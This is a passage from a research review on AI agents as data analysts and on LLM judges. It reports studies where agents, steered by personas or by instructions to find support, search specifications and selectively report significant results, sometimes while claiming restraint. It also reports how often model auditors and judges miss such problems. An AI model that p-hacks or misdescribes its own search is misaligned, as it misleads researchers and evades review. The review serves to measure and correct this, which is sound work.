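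Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran the same kind of exercise with agents, using the football data, a randomized trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and US election surveys that record how much television news people watch. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and a fixed estimand, and had to decide whether the data supported the hypothesis. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, all from 2025.

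The researchers also gave each agent one of five personas, each a description in the prompt of the attitude to take. One was neutral, one expected the hypothesis to be false, and one expected it to be true. The other two told the agent to search for the most supportive specification it could defend, and the stronger version added that the user did not care how it did so.

An auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full transcript of each run, scored it on 13 dimensions of method and gave an overall verdict. It passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs (67%). The runs that passed still disagreed, and on the election surveys they differed even on the direction of the effect. Agents were least likely to call the hypothesis supported with the sceptical persona and most likely to with the strongest search instruction. The shares differed by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 points on the programming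 trial. Most of this gap came from the instruction to search, since results under the sceptical and enthusiastic personas differed only modestly.

The auditor rejected between 21% and 23% of runs with the first three personas, but 53% and 57% with the two that searched for support. Rejecting these runs narrowed the gap in conclusions but did not close it.

Pass rates for the different models are harder to interpret, because the auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the analysts. It rejected 18% of Sonnet's runs, 26% and 48% of the two Qwen models' runs, and 28% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Sonnet may have done better work, or the auditor may have favoured work like its own (self-preference), and these figures are consistent with both explanations. Comparisons within one model avoid most of this problem. For Sonnet, the auditor rejected 5% of neutral runs and 48% of runs with the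 strongest search instruction.

### How a belief changes the search

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, recorded every specification their agents tried. They chose four questions on which researchers disagree, including how immigration affects public support for the welfare state and how coffee affects health. For each question, they wrote two personas with opposing beliefs. They ended both with an instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and did not ask for a particular result in either.

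Each agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds and saw the results of one round before planning the next. It then chose one of its 100 specifications to report. Twenty agents ran for each persona, producing 160 reports in total. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

The personas led to different conclusions on all four questions. On immigration, the agents estimated how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average estimates from the pro-immigration and anti-immigration agents differed by 2.0 percentage points. Among 42 human teams that had analysed the same surveys, the gap between researchers with opposing views was 2.8 points. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures to create null data, the gap between the agents was still 0.8 points.

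In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got almost the same results. The gap widened over the next nine rounds as they used earlier results to decide what to try, and it widened again when they chose which specification to report. In one case, two agents found nearly the same negative association in a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent attributed it to other differences between countries and added controls for them. A reviewer would have no reason to object to those controls. But an agent that looks for confounding only when a result contradicts its assigned belief will tend to get results that agree with that belief.

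How the agents measured immigration mattered most. Specifications that used the share of residents born abroad mostly gave negative estimates, while those that used the rate of new arrivals tended to give positive ones. The pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using arrivals. The two measures arguably correspond to different estimands, so some of the disagreement was about which question to answer. But a gap remained when the researchers fixed both the immigration measure and the outcome in advance, so the choice of question cannot explain all of the disagreement.

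### What the reviewers saw

Before any review, another agent checked the reported analyses and fixed problems with their standard errors and significance tests. GPT-5.4 then reviewed all 160 and passed 137 (86%). People with doctoral-level training in statistics reviewed 40 of them, with three reviewers per analysis, without knowing that agents had done the work. For 31 of the 40, at least two of the three reviewers passed the analysis.

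These reviewers received a summary of the final specification that listed its outcome, sample, control variables, model and method for the standard errors. The summary did not mention the other 99 specifications, so no reviewer could have detected the selection. Bertran and colleagues' auditor read whole transcripts, so it could have seen an agent searching through specifications.

The human verdicts also give little indication of which analyses were sound, even though the panel passed 31 out of 40. Miao, Pritchard and Zou measured agreement between the reviewers with Gwet's AC1, a relative of kappa that is less affected when most of the work passes, and it averaged only 0.30. The average reviewer passed 69% of analyses. Together these figures imply that two reviewers agreed about 60% of the time, while two people who each passed 69% at random would agree about 57% of the time. A majority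 of three such random reviewers would pass 77% of analyses, almost exactly the panel's rate.

### Why framing mattered less in other studies

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the same immigration question to Claude Code, running on Opus 4.7, and to Codex, running on GPT-5.5. Each agent analysed the data 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with a prompt that stated the belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. Stating the belief changed some of the methods but hardly affected the results. The average estimate moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in two runs with the neutral prompt and five with the belief prompt, and Codex did so in three and four. These increases could easily be chance.

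A third prompt told the agents to try other defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code then supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from two, yet the share of its estimates that were negative and significant rose only from 19% to 26%. With the neutral prompt, ten of its conclusions quoted a decision rule from the analysis plan, such as requiring four of six outcomes to be significant. With the third prompt, only two did. In one run, it counted a p-value of 0.10 as support. Codex's supporting verdicts rose only from three to five.

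*Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher et al., 2026) also studied how prompts affect agents' statistical analyses. (P-hacking is searching for an analysis that gives a significant result.) According to Miao, Pritchard and Zou, framing alone had only modest effects in that study, but explicit prompting could get agents to inflate their estimates. This account is hard to reconcile with the one in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026), which cites the study as evidence that AI systems frequently p-hack without human direction.

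The other three studies differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Bertran and colleagues | Miao, Pritchard and Zou | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses in each run | Agent decides | 100, of which it reports one | Agent decides, and reports them all |
| Main measure | Verdict and p-value | The one reported estimate | Average of all estimates, and verdict |
| Effect of stating a belief | Modest | Opposing conclusions | Very small |
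| Effect of asking for support | Large | Not tested | Large for Claude Code, small for Codex |

Alizadeh and colleagues stated the belief once, at the start. Miao, Pritchard and Zou emphasized it more in their prompts, reminding the agent of its perspective at the start of every round and telling it to trust its own judgement about which findings were credible.

The studies also differed in how much the agents searched. An agent that must fit 100 specifications and report one has many chances to find a result that suits its belief. Alizadeh and colleagues let their agents choose how many models to fit, and with the neutral prompt Claude Code fit an average of 53 and Codex 18. Fixing the estimand, as Bertran and colleagues did, also leaves an agent fewer choices, but it did not remove the gap when Miao, Pritchard and Zou tried it.

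The choice of measure matters because an average over all of a run's estimates does not show which ones the agent emphasised. Claude Code's verdicts could therefore reverse while its estimates stayed much the same. The choice of measure explains only part of the difference, since Miao, Pritchard and Zou also found a gap in the tenth-round averages. The models may also respond differently to personas. No study has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

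### The m-value

If one sound analysis can mislead, a reader needs to know how it compares with the other sound analyses of the same data. Miao, Pritchard and Zou propose a number for this, the m-value (short for "multiverse value"), and a procedure for estimating it that they call Agentic Bootstrap. A language model first writes personas with opposing beliefs, and the researchers add a neutral one. Several agents then analyse the data with each persona and log every specification they fit. AI reviewers repair these specifications where they can and discard those with major errors. The rest form a reference set, and the m-value shows how far out in this set the reported result lies:

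m = 2 × min(share of results ≤ t, share of results ≥ t)

Here t is the reported result, such as an estimate or a z-score. Suppose the reference set for the clinic trial contains 200 sound analyses, and an agent reports that the programme raised the quit rate by 0.08. If only four of the 200 give 0.08 or more, the smaller share is 0.02 and m is 0.04. An m-value is based on how the result would vary across different analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value is based on how it would vary if the same analysis were applied to new data.

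For the immigration question, 60 agent runs produced a reference set of 4,392 specifications at a cost of about $100. The middle 95% of their z-scores ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so sound analyses of the same surveys could give a strongly negative effect or a significantly positive one. Of 897 specifications reported by the 42 human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they had been random draws from the reference set.

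Miao, Pritchard and Zou consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams. Another possible explanation is that only the agents' specifications had gone through repair and review. A human analysis that ignored clustering would have an inflated z-score and could fall in the tail without any selection. In addition, about a fifth of the human specifications used types of model that the agents never tried.

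The m-value assumes that the reference set represents the analyses a competent researcher might have chosen. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich object in *Inference After Coding Agents* (2026) that whoever writes the prompts can change the m-value. Suppose someone adds 50 analyses of the clinic trial by agents with an enthusiastic persona, and 11 of them give 0.08 or more. The share of analyses at or above 0.08 rises to 15 in 250, and m rises from 0.04 to 0.12, although neither the data nor the reported analysis has changed. Miao, Pritchard and Zou acknowledge that m depends on the reference set and recommend publishing the full procedure. When they rebuilt the set with GPT-5.4, 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold.

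An unusual result can also be the right one. If most of the agents ignored clustering and the reviewers missed the error, a correct analysis of the clinic trial might get a small m-value. A small m-value is therefore a reason to ask why the author chose that analysis.

### Reviewing choices across many runs

A reviewer with hundreds of analyses to assess can save work by judging each kind of choice once. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a system for this. In it, a fork is a question analysts have to answer, such as how to calculate the standard errors, and its options are the different answers.

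Language models first find the lines in each script that carry out an analytic decision and link them to any sentence in the report that describes it. They then merge different wordings of the same action into one option. Two options belong to the same fork if a competent analyst could not sensibly use both in one script. When the evidence is unclear, a person decides. Other systems often sort decisions into categories fixed in advance, which can miss some choices. Bertran and colleagues' categories did not cover about a third of the 1,120 choices extracted from these football analyses.

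Balaji and colleagues applied ForkSCOPE to 204 of those agent analyses, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and to scripts from 19 of the human teams. It found 3,946 decisions, which it reduced to 777 options at 317 forks. Most forks came up in only a few analyses. To find the important ones, the researchers looked for forks that at least a quarter of the analyses reached and where the analysts really divided. They measured division by the effective number of options:

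effective options = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

Each s is the share of analyses that chose one option. An even split between two options gives 2, and a 90–10 split gives about 1.2. Seventeen forks scored above the cutoff of 1.5 and met the quarter requirement. Of the forks the researchers tested, the method for calculating standard errors was most strongly linked to whether an agent called the hypothesis supported.

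In the clinic trial, the options at this fork would include clustering by clinic and clustering by patient. A reviewer who rejected clustering by patient would need to do so only once and could then find every run that used it. The viewer shows how much each fork contributes to the variation in results but hides which way each option shifts them, so reviewers cannot favour the options that lead to the answer they want.

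Balaji and colleagues also found that reports are a poor substitute for code. From the written report alone, the system recovered about 64% of the agents' decisions and 53% of the human teams'. It classed between 7% and 9% of decisions as present in the code but never stated in the report.

Fork-level review assumes that the language models have grouped the choices correctly. Like BLADE's pool of accepted choices, it also assumes that checking each choice separately is enough. It uses only the scripts the agents submitted, so it can show that an author had many defensible options but not whether the author tried them and kept the best.

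### Replaying the agent on resampled data

Unlike a human analyst, an agent can start an analysis again with no memory of what it found. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how much an agent's choice of analysis depended on the result, and then correct the p-value. In November 2026 they reported results for four current agents that were asked for a compelling finding in simulated data with no effects. The agents produced significant results between 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 98% of the time, and the rate for GPT-6.1-Sol was 88%.

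The correction has four steps:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports an analysis with p-value p.
2. The researcher draws many smaller random samples from the data and runs the agent's finished code on each. This sorts the samples into a favourable group, where the same analysis gives a p-value of p or less, and an unfavourable group.
3. Fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt, analyse samples from both groups. The researcher records how often they choose the original analysis.
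4. A formula combines the two rates.

If a₁ is the rate in the favourable group and a₀ is the rate in the unfavourable group, then

corrected p = p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀)

Suppose an agent reports p = 0.03. Its copies choose the same analysis on 30 of 40 favourable samples and 50 of 200 unfavourable ones, so a₁ is 0.75 and a₀ is 0.25. The corrected p-value is 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.2425), or about 0.085, and the result is no longer significant. If the two rates were equal, the p-value would stay at 0.03.

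In simulations, the correction reduced the false positive rate to nearly the intended 5%. Agents differed in how much they selected, and their own accounts did not always match what they did. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, but it was still 2.42 times as likely to choose an analysis when that analysis gave a significant result. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same specification. Some agents also corrected for the number of tests they had run, but Gunsilius and colleagues found that this did not solve the problem, because the agents had chosen which tests to count after seeing the data.

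The correction relies on several assumptions. The original p-value must be valid for an analysis chosen in advance, so the correction does not fix an analysis that ignores clustering. The agent must describe its analysis accurately, and the comparison between the original and the copies must be correct. The agent must also choose the original analysis reasonably often, but an instruction as open as "find me something interesting" may produce a different analysis every time. Its preference for favourable results must be similar in small samples and in the full data. The researcher must have written the prompt without looking at the results, because the replays cannot reproduce a person who keeps rewording the question.

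The samples also have to keep related observations together, which in the clinic trial means drawing whole clinics. The simulations used samples one tenth the size of the original, and a sample that small would contain only two clinics. The method needs far more independent units than that trial has.

Replaying and the m-value can lead to different conclusions about the same analysis. Under replaying, an agent that always picked the same unusual specification would need no correction, because its choice would not depend on the result, but its m-value could be very small. Gunsilius and colleagues also report that the latest models are hard to steer with personas. If so, personas may no longer produce the variety of analyses that the m-value requires.

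### Committing to an analysis before a later model exists

Preregistration means committing publicly to a hypothesis and an analysis before seeing the data. It prevents selection by leaving few analyses to choose from. As a partial illustration, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written specification of one human team from the football study and let them depart from it where necessary. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's estimate, so the choices the team had left unstated made little difference.

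Thomas and colleagues adapt preregistration to research where a language model produces the data. For example, a researcher may ask a model to read people's food diaries and judge on which of two days each person ate fewer calories. The model is available at any time, so the researcher can keep changing the prompt until the answers suit the hypothesis. Under the proposed protocol, the researcher settles the prompt and the analysis using current models, registers both along with a rule for which future models are eligible, and then uses the first eligible model released. Over the period Thomas and colleagues studied, the average wait for an eligible model would have been about two weeks.

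Thomas and colleagues tested 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models, using two tasks where the true answer was known. They counted a combination as a successful hack if it showed an effect that did not exist. In the food diary task, 32 of 44 successful hacks failed on the next model. The other task was to detect AI-written peer reviews in a set that predated such tools, and 17 of 23 successful hacks failed on the next model. They also followed their own protocol in an experiment registered in March 2026, in which six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on the next one, Grok 4.20.

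Many of the food diary hacks were probably luck. The true rate was 50%, and a hack needed only 53 of 100 answers in the desired direction, which a fair coin would produce about 31% of the time. Across all valid combinations of model and settings in that task, 24% reached the threshold. After a success, the next model reached it 27% of the time, so success with one model barely raised the chance of success with the next. The protocol is well suited to exposing such lucky results, but the experiment provides less evidence about prompts that bias every model in the same direction.

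Waiting for a new model would also help less when an agent analyses an existing dataset. In Thomas and colleagues' tasks, the data are the model's answers, so a new model produces new data, whereas the patients' outcomes in the clinic trial stay the same. A researcher could find the one specification in 20 that gives a significant result, register it and wait, and the next model would run the same code and get the same p-value. If the registration left the method open, the new agent could search through specifications itself. To guard against both problems, the researcher would have to register a full specification before the six-month outcomes arrived, or test it at clinics that were not in the trial.

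## How far model judges agree with human experts

Several of the findings above depend on model judges, such as the auditor that passed 67% of the runs in Bertran and colleagues' study. Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human experts. Agreement ranges from near-perfect to no better than guessing, mostly because researchers ask judges to decide very different things.

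### Choices in building a model judge

A basic model judge reads a fixed set of material and gives a verdict. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write this as

verdict = J(x, C)

where x is the work and C is everything else in the prompt, such as the question, the grading criteria and perhaps a reference answer. Apart from x and C, the judge has only what the model learned in training. If the agent's report on the clinic trial gives a standard error of 0.02 without explaining how the agent calculated it, the judge can suspect a mistake but can't confirm one. An agentic judge could open the data, refit the model with clinics in it and get 0.037. You and colleagues call a judge agentic only if it carries out some specific check and uses the result, so asking the same model five times and counting votes does not qualify.

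*When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) distinguishes between scoring one piece of work, choosing between two, and going through a checklist. An overall score of 7 out of 10 could mean one serious error in a good report or mediocre work throughout. Choosing between two analyses doesn't establish whether either is valid. A checklist of separate criteria, or rubric, shows where the work failed, but the judge may miss any fault that no criterion covers.

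In Zhang and Branson's study, judges given a reference answer detected more faults but also raised more false alarms. Ai, Miao and colleagues (2026) use both a reference and a rubric in *SciVisAgentBench*. Their judge compares the image an agent produced from scientific data with an expert's image, using criteria that experts wrote for the task. The researchers grade mainly the outcome and leave the agent's process to future work because verdicts on transcripts are hard to reproduce.

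The wording of a criterion also affects which analyses pass. Here are two possible criteria for the clinic trial:

- Badly written: "The analysis is statistically rigorous and uses clustered standard errors."
- Well written: "The standard error or p-value for the programme's effect allows for the random allocation of whole clinics. A mixed model with a random effect for clinic, standard errors clustered by clinic, or a comparison of clinic averages would each satisfy this. Clustering by patient would not."

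The bad criterion combines two conditions, so it's unclear how the judge should grade work that meets only one. Graders will also disagree about what counts as rigorous. Because the criterion names a single technique, it can fail valid work and pass invalid work, as can a program that searches the code for clustering. The good criterion covers one thing and accepts any of the usual valid methods. But only someone who already knew that clustering was a danger in this trial could have written it, so the expert has done the hardest part of the assessment before the judge sees any work.

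### The first agentic judge

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of an agentic judge and tested it on three coding agents running on GPT-4o. The agents attempted 55 AI development tasks with 365 requirements, such as saving images in a given folder at a set resolution. Three experts graded every requirement separately, then debated their differences until they reached a consensus. The table shows how often each grader matched that consensus.

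| Grader | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge, no transcript | 84% | 65% | 60% |
| Agentic judge, no transcript | 89% | 84% | 90% |
| Plain judge, with transcript | 69% | 72% | 71% |
| Agentic judge, with transcript | 92% | 87% | 90% |
| Individual experts | 83–93% | 76–91% | 78–90% |

The comparison favours the experts because each of them helped form the consensus. The plain judge scored 84% on MetaGPT, but a judge that marked every requirement as unmet would have scored 78%, because that agent met only 22% of them.

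Most of the agentic judge's advantage came from finding the right files. On OpenHands, the judge agreed with human experts 65% of the time with no help, 76% with a map of the project, 82% when it could also read files, and 90% when it could locate the files a requirement referred to.

Yu's review overstates these results. It reports that the agentic judge differed from the human majority 0.3% of the time, compared with 31% for a plain judge. In the original paper, these figures are differences between totals. The agentic judge marked 42.62% of the requirements as met by OpenHands, and the experts marked 42.89%, a gap of 0.27 points. The gap is small because the judge's false passes and false fails almost cancelled out. It differed from the experts on 9.6% of the individual requirements (about 35). The plain judge with transcripts had the same gap in totals but differed from the experts on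 29% of the requirements.

Agentic judges do not always have such a large advantage. You et al. compared five of them on three benchmarks, mostly of human preferences, and found uneven gains. A judge may have little to look up when deciding which of two answers people would prefer.

### Checking stated requirements

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested plain judges on a much larger set. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, pairs each of 2,458 criteria with either a research report written by an AI system or the transcript of a coding agent. The transcripts are about seven times as long as the reports. Hired annotators and an internal group independently labelled each criterion as satisfied or not, and the researchers rechecked every case where the two groups differed. Eighteen models then judged the criteria one at a time.

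The scores are balanced accuracies multiplied by 100, so a judge that marks every criterion as satisfied would score 50, even on the coding transcripts, where 83% of the criteria were satisfied.

| Grader | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 94.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4 (GPT-5.4) |
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal group | 93.6 | 86.2 |
| Average of the two human groups | 94.5 | 90.5 |

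On research reports, the best model did about as well as the people. On coding transcripts it came close to the human average, but the hired annotators scored five points higher. The human scores are also a little too high. The recheck covered only the labels on which the groups differed, so any mistake that both groups made stayed in the reference labels. Both groups get credit for those mistakes, and a model that gave the correct verdict is marked wrong.

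Even judges with the best scores can often get at least one criterion in a rubric wrong. If a judge gets each criterion right 89.4% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all ten criteria in a rubric right only about a third of the time.

Judges were generally weaker on the logic and facts of research reports than on format and numbers. GPT-5.4, for instance, scored 95.1 on format but 86.4 on logic. On coding transcripts, the hardest criteria were about tool use and following rules, where the evidence may be spread over dozens of steps. The judges made two main errors. Some accepted partial evidence, which in the clinic trial might mean passing a report that mentions clustering but leaves it out of the model. Others added requirements that were not in the criterion, such as specific wording.

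Asking a judge about several criteria at once saves money but can reduce accuracy. All six models tested did worse with four or five coding criteria in one call than with one, often by ten points or more. On research reports, the changes were small and went in both directions. Asking a model several times and taking the majority verdict helped, more on coding transcripts than on research reports, but most of the gain came from the first three to five votes.

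RuVerBench leaves out criteria that call for a subjective preference, combine several conditions or depend on missing information. The researchers found about 6% of the original criteria ambiguous or impossible to verify. The scores therefore measure how well a judge can check a requirement that someone else has stated clearly, and are much weaker evidence of whether it could decide for itself that a method was inappropriate.

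### Choosing between research proposals

Models do far worse when they have to judge a piece of work as a whole. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether they can choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four reading each proposal, discussing it in pairs and revising their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher reported strong confidence and scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

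In August 2026, the best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as that researcher 60% of the time. The other 18 scored within the range expected from guessing. When other researchers scored the proposals without having discussed them with the first researcher, their scores favored the same proposal 77% of the time.

Fable 5's result could be partly luck, since the best of 19 independent guessers would reach 60% about four times in ten. But Baig and colleagues found that its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and that more effort produced a similar gain when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved with effort in both formats. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

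Opus wrote each proposal in response to a question. The rubric told graders not to focus on how well the proposal answered it, but the models often did, which caused some of their errors. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, so it must have done badly on the 18 pairs whose proposals came from the same question. When the researchers removed the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs, a gain of only about three pairs.

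A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough resources to form a considered opinion. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. The result may therefore understate what models and experts could do with more time.

A score of 95 on RuVerBench doesn't conflict with a score of 60 on TASTE, even though guessing would give 50 on both, because the judging tasks differ. In RuVerBench, a person has already decided what matters and the judge only has to find the evidence, whereas a judge in TASTE has to decide how to weigh an important question against a weak plan. Experts also agreed more often on RuVerBench, where two groups gave the same label 90% of the time, than on TASTE, where researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons before discussion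 and filtering.

Assessing a statistical method involves both kinds of judgement. Whether an analysis of the clinic trial allowed for clustering has a clear answer, but whether the agent had a good enough reason to exclude some patients is closer to the questions in TASTE. Those questions are about which proposal is better, though, and that depends partly on how important the research would be, so TASTE's 60% is not an estimate of how well models judge validity.

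*SoundnessBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring judgments of validity, because it tests whether models can separate sound research proposals from unsound ones. Llama 3.3 70B, an old model, accepted every proposal that experts considered sound but rejected only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a harsher prompt, it rejected 55.6% of the unsound proposals but accepted only 74.4% of the sound ones. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.65. A test like TASTE can't detect this leniency, because the judge has to reject one proposal in every pair.

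### Averages and single transcripts

A judge can rank models well and still score individual pieces of work unreliably. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) asked agents running on ten models to work out which of 20 mechanisms governed a simulated chemical reaction. Each agent could choose the conditions for five experiments. Two judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored the agents' reasoning from 0 to 2 on each of four steps.

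Two researchers with chemistry expertise independently scored 60 transcripts, six from each model, on two of these steps: whether the agent predicted how the results would differ between mechanisms, and whether its proposed experiment would tell those mechanisms apart. The table gives Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two graders rank the work identically and 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

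| Step and graders | Single transcripts | Model averages |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: the two experts | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Prediction: each expert and the judges | 0.59 and 0.72 | 0.86 and 0.92 |
| Prediction: the two judges | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Experiment design: the two experts | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Experiment design: each expert and the judges | 0.41 and 0.54 | 0.58 and 0.82 |
| Experiment design: the two judges | 0.55 | 0.98 |

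Agreement is usually higher on averages because random errors cancel out. Suppose each score is the model's typical quality plus an error that is independent between graders and transcripts. If B is the variance in quality between models, W is the variance of a grader's errors, and n is the number of transcripts per model, then

correlation between averages = B / (B + W/n)

When B and W are equal, two graders have a correlation of 0.5 on single transcripts, 0.86 on averages of six and 0.98 on averages of 40. The judges' correlations for experiment design are close to these, at 0.55 on single transcripts and 0.98 on averages of 40. A reader can use the averages to find out which model plans experiments best, but needs the much lower single-transcript figures to decide whether to trust one analysis.

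The two judges' averages for experiment design also agreed far better than the two experts' averages did, but this does not mean the judges are more accurate. The judges' averages covered 40 transcripts per model, while the experts' covered only six. The experts' agreement of 0.60 is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.26 to 0.91. On single transcripts, the experts agreed with each other more than the judges did.

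Judges can also agree because they reward the same superficial feature. When Kuroki and colleagues explicitly told the agents to work through all four steps, the judges scored the agents' written predictions higher for all nine models tested. But there was no clear sign that the agents were choosing better experiments. The share of mechanisms they identified correctly changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

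The sample contained little work that the judges considered bad. In the 48 expert-rated transcripts from models other than the judges, both judges gave a 0 for prediction only three times and never gave a 0 for experiment design. The study therefore provides almost no evidence on whether the judges can recognize a useless experiment.

### Panels and correlated errors

A majority vote of several judges can be more accurate than a single judge, but it helps less when the judges find the same cases difficult, because they will often be wrong together. If their errors were independent, five judges who are each right 80% of the time would produce a correct majority 94% of the time.

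Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured this by sampling the same judge repeatedly on pairs of chatbot answers. They represented the dependence between votes with an error correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 when every vote on a case is the same. In their model, the chance of a correct vote varies from case to case according to a beta distribution with parameters

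α = p(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1)

where p is the accuracy of a single vote. With p at 80% and ρ at 0.7, five votes give a correct majority only 80.7% of the time, so the four extra votes add less than one point.

The correlations they measured were about this high or higher. On one benchmark, ρ was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Predictions that assumed independence had a median error of about eight points on this benchmark, while those that used ρ had a median error of less than one point.

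Mixing different models doesn't solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues found that mixed panels also did worse than independent errors would predict. Mixing may still help somewhat, because the models have different weaknesses. RuVerBench compared the mistakes of three of the strongest judges, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and found an average overlap of only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding transcripts. If overlap means the share of a pair's mistakes that both models made, independent errors would give roughly 4% and 7%, so the models still fail together several times as often as they would by chance.

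Repeated votes can only correct errors that vary from one call to the next. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that a judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of 2,160 agent runs, but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2%. More votes from that judge would hardly change the result. The disagreement also doesn't show which grader was wrong, since the benchmark's scoring can be wrong too.

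### How expert disagreement limits what a score can show

A judge's measured accuracy depends on the experts who provide the labels. If the judge is right with probability a, the experts' label is right with probability r, and their errors are independent, then on a yes-or-no question

measured agreement = a × r + (1 − a)(1 − r)

A perfect judge will score only 85% against labels that are 85% accurate. In TASTE, researchers agree with each other 77% of the time. If they are equally accurate and their errors are independent, each picks the better proposal about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then score about 87%, and Fable 5's 60% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 64%. Errors in the labels therefore explain only a small part of its shortfall.

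The formula does not hold if the judge and the experts make the same mistakes. Suppose reviewers who know nothing about clustering accept every analysis of the clinic trial that ignores it, and a judge does the same. The judge and the reviewers will agree on all of those analyses and be wrong about each one. This could easily happen, because many published trials have ignored clustering.

A judge can also match or exceed the human level of agreement simply because the humans disagree so much. Yang and colleagues measured agreement with kappa. On a set of technical questions, the best judge reached 0.62, above the humans' 0.56. On a set of chatbot answers, the best judge had a higher kappa, 0.75, but fell short of the humans' 0.92. When human agreement is barely above chance, as it was among the reviewers in Miao, Pritchard and Zou's study, matching it means very little.

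Experts can remove some of this disagreement by talking. In TASTE, agreement rose from 53% to 68% after researchers discussed the proposals and the team kept only judgements made with strong confidence. Some disagreements arose because one person had misread a proposal, which discussion can fix, but others were about whether a technique would work. Discussion also takes time. The three experts in Zhuge and colleagues' study spent about 58 hours grading and another 28.5 reaching a consensus, although a majority vote of their original grades matched that consensus on 94% to 95% of the requirements.

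Where experts still disagree after discussion, there may be no single correct label. Two statisticians might both understand the clinic trial but differ on whether to exclude patients who moved away before the six months were up. Treating only one answer as correct would penalize a model judge for giving the other, defensible verdict. An evaluation is more informative if it reports how the experts divided and measures accuracy only on cases where the right verdict is clear, such as a sound analysis to which a researcher has deliberately added an error.

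## Whether model judges notice planted flaws in methods

A planted flaw is an error that a researcher deliberately adds to sound work. The researcher knows which error the judge should find, so no experts have to decide whether the analysis is valid. For example, the researcher could take a correct report on the clinic trial, replace the method with a plain comparison of patients, change the standard error from 0.037 to 0.02, adjust the p-value and conclusion to match, and leave everything else alone.

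Planting a flaw in an analysis tests a judge only if the edit makes the analysis worse. If the tester replaced a mixed model with a comparison of clinic averages, a judge that raised no objection would be correct. The flaw also has to be visible in the material the judge receives, without odd wording that gives it away. The judge should assess the unaltered version too, because a judge that objects to everything will catch every planted flaw.

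### Pairs that differ by about twenty words

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark of paired proposals for machine learning experiments. One proposal in each pair describes an experiment from a published paper, and the other is the same text with one methodological flaw added. The papers came from three leading conferences between 2024 and 2026, and the organisers had selected each one for a talk or other special attention.

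Claude Opus 4.6 first listed the facts of one important experiment from a paper, marking anything the paper left out as unspecified. It then turned the list into a proposal. Several separate model calls checked the list against the paper and the proposal against the list. Opus 4.6 then planned a flaw and edited the proposal to introduce it. The median proposal has about 1,050 words, and the median edit changed 2% of the text.

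Further automatic checks rejected a pair if the edit matched another version of the experiment in the paper, or if a single experiment could satisfy both descriptions. They also rejected pairs whose flaw a reader could not detect without the paper. The researchers then removed pairs that a group of models had answered correctly, which left 1,858 pairs from 981 papers.

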